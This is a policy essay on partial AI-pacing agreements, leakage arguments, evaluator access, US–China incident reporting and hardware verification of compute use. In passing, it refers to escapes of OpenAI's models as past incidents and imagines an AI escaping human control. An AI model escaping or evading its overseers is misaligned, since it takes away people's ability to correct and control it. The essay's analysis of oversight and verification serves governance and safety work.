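Evaluators can also raise money without an agreement. METR (2026) secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents and evaluate monitoring systems. It also reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators embedded in several frontier companies would know many more secrets worth stealing, and a government would be reluctant to admit them if it doubted they could protect those secrets.

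The White House Accord should produce more people who know how to examine an AI company. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six signatory companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so companies may hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

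Auditors could learn a lot from this about testing a company's monitoring, but nothing about checking a limit on development, because the Accord contains none. Leicht and Singer point out that the industry has not agreed on what pacing would mean. A limit could apply to models' capabilities, to the use of computing power, or to the balance between developing new models and serving customers with existing ones. Even with complete access, an evaluator can't report a breach of an undefined limit. Even a leaky agreement would make its parties choose a definition and find out whether evaluators can measure it.

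### Incident reports between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024, then none for about two years (Xiao Qian, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, 2026). Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks regular dialogue could build technical confidence even while the two countries compete.

The talks have since resumed. American and Chinese teams discussed AI in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the next exchange, planned for November, was still pending on November 17. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, but AsiaOne's account mentions no formal session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the planned exchange took place. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

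The incident channel could be useful practice for a wider agreement, because using it requires officials to decide which accidents are serious enough to report, how much to reveal about them and whom to call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. The channel remains mostly a plan, though, as long as neither government has said who will answer an alert.

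None of this requires limiting AI development. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value the talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Both governments can want such information about each other and still reject any slowdown. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

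### Verification built into data centres and chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes several ways to check how a rival uses its computing power without seeing its secrets:

- Meters could record a data centre's power use. Training tends to draw more power than running finished models, with large coordinated peaks, though an operator might disguise one as the other.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the declared work, much as tax authorities check a sample of receipts.
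- A trusted AI system could read confidential records, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of everything else.
- Security hardware in the chips could produce evidence of what they had been doing.

No one has yet made these methods reliable enough for an agreement between rivals. IFP says that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI, even by optimistic estimates. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to use blunter tools, such as large-scale inspections or closing data centres.

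*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the chip-based method, in which each AI chip would have a separate security processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. An international body would begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, then develop a design that rival states could trust. It would also keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres.

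A security chip is hard to trust because a government could hide a weakness in its design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a security processor to the same specification. The chip would shut down if the two processors gave different answers, so neither bloc could cheat through a flaw in its own processor. Other countries could rely on the chip too, as long as they believed the two blocs weren't colluding.

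Inspectors would also take some finished chips apart. If they test a random fraction p of all chips and a cheat has tampered with n of them, the chance that they test at least one of these is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors test one chip in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and a 95% chance if 3,000 are altered. They would almost certainly catch anyone who altered enough chips for a large secret training run. But Aarne and Petrie note that a single altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and the chance of testing that device is 0.1%.

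What a partial agreement could contribute here depends on who joins. The United States and China could develop the two-processor design together, and third countries could adopt it later. A group of democracies would gain engineering experience, but China might well refuse to install a security processor that its rivals had designed without it. IFP concedes that American government involvement could make other governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed probably matters more than international support.

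### Practising before there is a treaty

Inspectors need training, including practice against people trying to fool them, before they face a real cheat. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban held large exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, in which inspectors searched for signs of a mock test.

IFP proposes a contest that would do something similar for AI. Teams from companies or national AI institutes would each get a small data centre and sign mock agreements on how to use it. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. A cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of what AI companies spend on data centres. IFP also wants a consortium of government and industry to coordinate this work and build a complete data centre whose use outsiders can verify.

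IFP recommends that the US and China use their existing dialogue to develop matching guidelines for managing the risks when AI takes over AI research, and to discuss which verification methods they would accept and whether each side or a third party would apply them. Other countries with AI institutes should join the technical work, because American and Chinese companies both use data centres abroad. IFP cites the 2024 Seoul commitments as evidence that companies from both countries can sign up to common guidelines, but companies have kept those commitments poorly, so the precedent is weak.

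China has rejected slowing down, and its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. The two governments might then have only months to negotiate and could not invent a verification system in that time, so earlier preparation would be extremely valuable.

### How a weak agreement could spoil a later one

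A poor verification system may be worse than none if people trust it. If evaluators find no violations at the companies that let them in, politicians could conclude that frontier AI is under control, even if an undeclared data centre or a company outside the agreement is doing the dangerous work. The evaluators may also miss violations at the companies they inspect, particularly if those companies choose and pay them.

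Laws already create some of this risk. IFP says neither California's nor New York's frontier AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, yet people might assume that these laws would bring any serious accident to light.

A badly chosen threshold could also last too long. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would in two years take 10²⁴, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Unless the parties also slowed research into efficiency, a fixed cap would then permit models as capable as some it had ruled out when they signed. Aarne and Petrie recommend monitoring technical thresholds and renegotiating them, but companies that had planned around the old limit would have a reason to defend it.

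The first agreement might also satisfy the public without solving the main problem. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with fallout, countries took another 33 years to agree on a ban that covered underground tests. The loss of public pressure probably contributed to the delay, although the Cold War was also a major cause.

The ozone treaty's limits became much stricter within a few years. The treaty required its parties to review the science regularly, and an AI agreement could do the same. But without anything like the substitutes for CFCs, each tighter limit on AI would probably require the parties to give up more than the last.

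### Bostrom's list and the replies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a long list of ways a pause could go wrong in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Several of them would make a later agreement harder to reach:

- The pause comes too early, and people conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Rules are poorly designed, and filling in forms crowds out work that reduces risk.
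- Opinion on AI becomes so polarised that governments can't pass careful policies.
- AI companies close ranks against the pause, and safety researchers lose funding and influence.
- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban, and the world never gets the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom also worries about what could happen during the pause or just after it. Work could move underground, to less scrupulous developers, or into the military through a national security exemption. Some parties to an international agreement could cheat. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. The economy could fall into recession. People would live longer with dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, and would get less practice with weaker AI. When the pause ended, unused chips and ideas could produce a dangerous burst of progress.

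Critics of Bostrom's list of what could go wrong with a pause have replied that many of the items describe a pause that failed. They say a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so there would be no sudden burst of progress when it ended. That is a fair defence of a complete global pause, but not of a partial agreement, which leaves some capable developers unrestricted from the start. The critics make a stronger point when they add that a pause can fail without being worse than racing. The risks on Bostrom's list still have to be compared with the risks of developing AI at full speed.

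They also think that a pause in 2023 might have been too early but that one in 2026 is unlikely to be. The escapes of OpenAI's models make this more plausible, because the public can now see what a pause is meant to prevent. Still, people could easily lose patience if a slowdown required sacrifices from them and no further accidents followed, since a slowdown that worked would look the same as one that was never needed. Covid-19 is a discouraging example, because although governments learned to develop vaccines very quickly, many people came out of the pandemic less willing to accept restrictions.

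The critics expect a global pause to have no fixed length and to end when countries agree to end it. This seems to underestimate the risk that the pause could become permanent, since any country that benefits from it could keep it going if ending it requires everyone's consent. A partial agreement has the opposite weakness, because its parties can leave when they feel threatened, as five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty.

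The reply about totalitarianism is more convincing. Governments already control nuclear material and chemical weapons without running a police state, and large data centres are at least as easy to find. The comparison will weaken if it becomes possible to train dangerous models on a few machines.

### What governments could build anyway

Capacity counts in favour of a partial agreement only if governments and companies would not have built it otherwise.

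| Capacity | What can exist without limits on development | What an agreement with limits adds |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Access at companies that volunteer | Access at reluctant companies, and a limit to check |
| Auditors and control standards | Both, through law or a voluntary accord | Experience of judging whether a company is pacing |
| Incident reporting | A channel and regular talks | A binding duty to report, if the parties accept one |
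| Chip and data centre verification | Research, prototypes and contests | Installation in working data centres, and evidence of whether it survives real attempts to cheat |
| Tracking foreign data centres | Satellite images and other intelligence | Declarations to compare with the intelligence |
| Inspectors | Training and mock inspections | The right to enter real sites |

Most of the early work can be done without an agreement, and IFP chose its recommendations partly because they would be useful even if the dangers of automated AI research turn out to be small. Amodei thinks good practices can also spread by example. He says Anthropic's rivals become more interested in adopting a practice when new recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is one chief executive's flattering account of his own company, but it is consistent with Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before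 anyone required it to.

The items in the right-hand column are harder to get any other way. Contestants who pretend to cheat are competing for prizes, while real companies have billions of dollars at stake and know their own systems far better than any inspector. Companies that volunteer are also likely to be those with the least to hide, so an evaluation system that has worked only with them has not been tested on the hardest cases.

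Suppose a wide agreement would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a partial one would raise it by one point through leakage. Suppose also that the chance of reaching the wide agreement is 20% with no preparation and 30% with the partial agreement in place. The higher chance of a wide agreement then lowers the expected risk by two points, which outweighs the one point added by leakage.

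Now suppose that research, talks and exercises would have raised the chance of a wide agreement to 27% without any partial agreement. The partial agreement then adds only three percentage points to that chance. This lowers risk by 0.6 points, which is less than leakage raises it. If the partial agreement instead caused a backlash that cut the chance to 15%, it would raise risk both through leakage and by making a wide agreement less likely.

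The numbers are invented, but going by them, it seems better to start with research and exercises, which cause no leakage, than to accept a very leaky agreement just to get them. A modest limit on American companies might provide enough experience with real limits. It would show whether evaluators can detect a breach that a company wants to hide, while leaving the companies most of their lead. It would also need an early review date, so that a bad threshold could be changed before it became entrenched.

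## How leakage claims are used against restraint

People who oppose slowing AI development often say that China would benefit. They usually mean one of three things:

- "Others will continue": developers outside the agreement would carry on with what they had already planned. This is a coverage gap.
- "Work will move": developers outside would do more because the parties did less. This is leakage.
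- "We will lose": the parties would lose power relative to a rival. This could happen with no leakage at all.

Only leakage gives a direct reason to think an agreement is worse than none. If developers outside the agreement merely continue their work, the agreement achieves less than its supporters hoped. Losing ground to a rival can make an agreement harmful, but a critic has to explain how losing ground would raise total risk, for example by letting a less careful developer cross a dangerous threshold first.

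Suppose that without an agreement, the United States has an 80% chance of being first to build AI that surpasses people, and China has a 20% chance. If the United States is first, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. An agreement lowers that to 8% but raises China's chance of being first to 30%. The agreement reduces total risk unless a Chinese win is more than 64% likely to be catastrophic. Two people who agree completely about leakage could still disagree about that likelihood. Someone who worries only about accidents would probably think 64% too high, while someone who considers Chinese dominance a catastrophe in itself would put the figure at 100%, in which case the agreement raises total risk from 32% to about 36%.

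### American officials in September 2026

Dario Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September. The next day President Trump said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also suggested, without explaining how, that winning would help deal with the technology's risks. If it did, the American lead would lower total risk. A day later he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

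US House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an AI moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Two days later, he told reporters that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium, with serious consequences for national security, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

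Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been making the point for months. In June he called China getting ahead the biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Four days before Amodei's essay, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026).

These are all claims about relative power. None of the three men said that Chinese developers would do more work, or more dangerous work, because American ones had slowed down. They may believe it, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

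Bessent's version is too strong if taken literally. If nothing else mattered, even a huge reduction in the chance of losing control of AI could not justify a tiny increase in China's chance of winning. But an American AI that escaped human control could end American leadership as surely as a Chinese one could. Bessent also doesn't act as though nothing else matters. ChinaTechNews reported that in November he promoted talks with China meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

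Johnson and Bessent also said that AI companies were free to slow down on their own. "If they want to slow it down, they should," Johnson said, within minutes of warning about the loss of America's edge. Bessent said on 21 September that the companies "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

This is hard to reconcile with the warning about China. A company that slows by choice gives up as much of the lead as one that slows because of a law, and a voluntary slowdown also lets unwilling companies take customers and staff from those that slow. Johnson could reply that companies can reverse a voluntary slowdown quickly, while Congress might take years to repeal a moratorium, but that is a reason to write an end date into the law.

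David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, similarly told AI executives that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it" (quoted in Superville and Tang). But competitors who agree to limit what they make may be breaking antitrust law. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a waiver for that reason.

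### Pacing as a gift to China

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Open-weight models would not fit a system in which inspectors test each model and its owner can withdraw it.

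Leavy's main evidence is that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. But American companies were developing AI at full speed during that time, so a slowdown can't have caused those downloads. Leakage would be any additional users Qwen gained because new tests kept American open models off the market. Some users would probably switch, though free downloads bring a developer little money. The government could avoid most of this problem by exempting American open models that are no more capable than the best Chinese ones already available.

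The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not restrain AI, noting that five states had the bomb when that treaty was agreed and four more have acquired it since. But the treaty's effect depends on how many states would have the bomb without it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. The article credits American promises of protection, more than the treaty, for the restraint of most American allies. That may be right, but it doesn't suggest that the treaty caused any state to build a bomb.

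The same article makes a better point about defence. Hackers already use open-weight models in attacks, so a country that stopped improving its own AI could become less able to find and fix weaknesses in its software. This is one way the loss feared in "we will lose" could raise total risk. But the point applies mainly to agreements that restrict the use of AI for security work, and an agreement could exempt that work.

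### Companies use their rivals to argue both ways

AI companies mention their competitors when they explain why they keep building, and again when they ask for limits on everyone.

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier development across companies and countries. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would accomplish much less, and that any real slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

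The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July also said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. But OpenAI had earlier cited competition to argue against regulation when it warned of "regulatory arbitrage". That warning was a rare example of a real leakage claim, because OpenAI specified that work would move and why.

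A company can keep building while asking for limits on everyone without being hypocritical, and doing both makes sense if it can't achieve much by stopping alone. But a company with no interest in limits would say the same thing, so outsiders have to look at what else it does. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators before its competitors did, which is some evidence that it means what it says. A company that cited its rivals as a reason to keep building, then lobbied against every proposal to restrain them, would deserve much less trust.

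Saying that a lone pause would achieve much less than a joint one is also a weaker claim than saying it would be worse than no pause. If a lone pause by Anthropic achieved a tenth of what a joint pause would, it would still reduce risk slightly. Anthropic's safety policy makes the stronger claim, but that claim needs separate evidence about how careful its competitors are.

Critics of Anthropic focus on its interests. The Fudan analysis notes that the company confidentially filed for a stock market listing three days before its June proposal, soon after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion. A pause could also protect it from new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was already winning. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's funders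 paid them as much as the company's engineers earn, they would depend on those funders, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic.

Opponents of a slowdown also have interests. The Trump administration supports a data centre boom that is unpopular in many towns, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Interests like these are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make any of the claims false. OpenAI would have carried on if Anthropic had paused in June, whatever Anthropic gained by saying so. Interested people are also often the best informed, since a company knows its own plans to move better than anyone else does.

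### How China reads the debate

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times then argued that Amodei and his opponents in Washington wanted the same thing. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts describe both the call to slow down and the refusal of a moratorium as attempts to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, expects no company to slow down and says they "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

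American critics called Amodei's plan a gift to China, while Chinese critics called it a plan to hold China back. Each group focused on a different part of the plan. Slowing American companies would help China catch up, but refusing to sell China chips and cracking down on smuggling and remote access to data centres would make catching up harder. The net effect depends on how much the companies slow down and how well the government enforces the controls, so neither description is necessarily right.

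The Chinese complaint has a solid basis. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, observes that Amodei expects to need China's cooperation eventually but is openly trying to widen the American lead, and Amodei has said as much himself. But the Global Times is poor evidence of what China would do. Neither the commerce ministry's remark nor the foreign ministry's complaint about "fear-mongering" indicates whether Chinese developers would speed up, slow down or continue as before if American ones slowed down.

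These beliefs could change the leakage rate. If Chinese leaders see a slowdown as containment, they may put more money into AI than they otherwise would, which would be leakage. If they agree with Ma that no American company will really slow down, they have nothing to respond to yet. Either way, they would see the proposal as just a tactic, at least until they saw American companies slow down.

What American officials say can also affect whether China races. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute whom Qi quotes, thinks the United States expects other countries to treat it the way it would treat them. A Chinese official who hears the American president say that whoever wins AI wins has good reason to doubt that the United States would keep to a mutual slowdown. If China races as a result, that will seem to confirm what Trump and Johnson said.

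Other governments gave the proposal little support. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

### What European industry gained from the same argument

Climate policy shows how a leakage claim can be partly true and still win companies more help than they need. When the EU made companies hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, steel, cement and chemical producers warned that they might have to move abroad. The EU responded by giving permits away. From 2013, industries on its official leakage list got free permits for all of their emissions up to the level of an efficient plant. Other industries initially got free permits for 80% of that level, and this share was due to fall to 30% by 2020.

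An industry could get onto the list if its carbon costs were high compared with the value it added, if it traded a lot with countries outside the EU, or if it met a combined test of the two. Most of the listed industries qualified on trade alone, including some that emitted little carbon and so had little reason to leave.

Ralf Martin, Mirabelle Muûls, Laure de Preux and Ulrich Wagner tested whether the permits went to the right companies in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (2014). They interviewed managers at more than 700 manufacturing firms in six European countries to estimate how likely each firm was to cut back or move because of carbon prices, with and without free permits. They concluded that the EU was substantially overcompensating industry for the risk. The EU could have cut the risk of job losses by more than half by giving the same total value of permits to the firms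 whose decisions the permits would change most.

Targeting permits at the factories whose decisions they are most likely to change can reduce departures at no extra cost. Suppose two factories each receive permits worth €1 million. The first has a 1% chance of leaving with or without them. The second has a 30% chance of leaving with no permits, 20% with €1 million and 12% with €2 million. This split gives an expected loss of 0.21 factories. Giving all the permits to the second factory reduces that to 0.13.

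Managers had a reason to exaggerate how likely their firms were to leave, because a convincing threat was worth money. If they did exaggerate, the overcompensation was even larger than the study found. But the threat had some basis, because some German and Italian firms did shift investment abroad.

The EU kept its carbon price and gave industry free permits to limit leakage. It is now replacing many of those permits with a charge on imports. AI companies have not asked for the same kind of compensation, but Bessent accused them of something similar in September. He said that they warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked the government for a "liability shield", which would be good business for them and bad for the public. A government that receives such a request should ask which work would otherwise move, and where. The EU mostly relied on industry averages instead,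 with bad results.

### A test for leakage claims

Four questions can separate a good leakage argument from a slogan:

1. What is the leakage rate? A rough range is enough.
2. What is the baseline? The claim should count only work that outsiders would not have done anyway.
3. How much riskier is that work outside the agreement than inside it?
4. Would a remedy other than abandoning the agreement work?

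The first three supply what the break-even formula needs. The same questions apply to people who say leakage is nothing to worry about.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that if the United States accepts limits on its AI industry, other nations will use the chance to "either catch up or potentially even race ahead". They do not estimate a leakage rate. Rivals could catch up without any leakage, because a country that keeps to its existing plans will gain on one that slows down. McBride and Thierer also quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who says China and Russia have no plans to stop. By that account, most of the work expected there would happen with or without an agreement, so it is a coverage gap rather than leakage.

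McBride and Thierer think people exaggerate the dangers of AI, and they fear the loss of American power instead. They don't claim that foreign developers are more careless. If they are right about the dangers, their conclusion makes sense, since an agreement to reduce a small danger would do little good. But their argument then depends little on leakage, because they would have reason to oppose strict limits on American AI even if no work moved abroad.

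Their case is strongest on remedies. They doubt that a treaty with China could work, because rivals would refuse to give the deep access to models and data needed to check compliance. Nobody has yet built a verification system that disproves this. But they don't discuss restricting chips, which needs no cooperation from China, or an agreement that takes effect only once China has joined.

Johnson's claim that a moratorium would lose America's edge is better supported by the facts. With a lead of six to nine months, the United States would probably lose it during a year-long halt even if leakage were zero. But to erase a seven-month lead during a three-month halt, Chinese developers would have to work more than twice as fast as they do now. So Johnson's objection is a good one against a long American moratorium, but not against a short one or against Amodei's plan, which isn't a moratorium.

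Johnson says nothing about how careful Chinese developers are. Available remedies include a fixed end date, stricter chip controls, and a slowdown that leaves American research at least as fast as China's. He seems open to another, since he expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another", though he rejected an international agency to regulate AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez make the opposite mistake. According to the Washington Free Beacon, their bill would ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. They say it will "stop a global race" to automate jobs or build a destructive AI. It would do that only if other countries stopped too, and it can't make China cancel data centres it has already planned. They offer no estimate of how much extra work would start abroad. There is reason to expect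 some, because the ban would act on new investment, which is where leakage was clearest in carbon markets.

A more careful version of their argument would be quite strong. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and everyone else has 25, and that both would double in the next year. The ban would prevent the 75 units of American growth. If work abroad is three times as risky, the ban raises total risk only if other countries more than double their planned expansion of 25 units. The ban on exports would make that difficult, because most of those countries need American-designed chips. On these numbers, the bill could well reduce total risk, though at an enormous economic cost and without ending the race.
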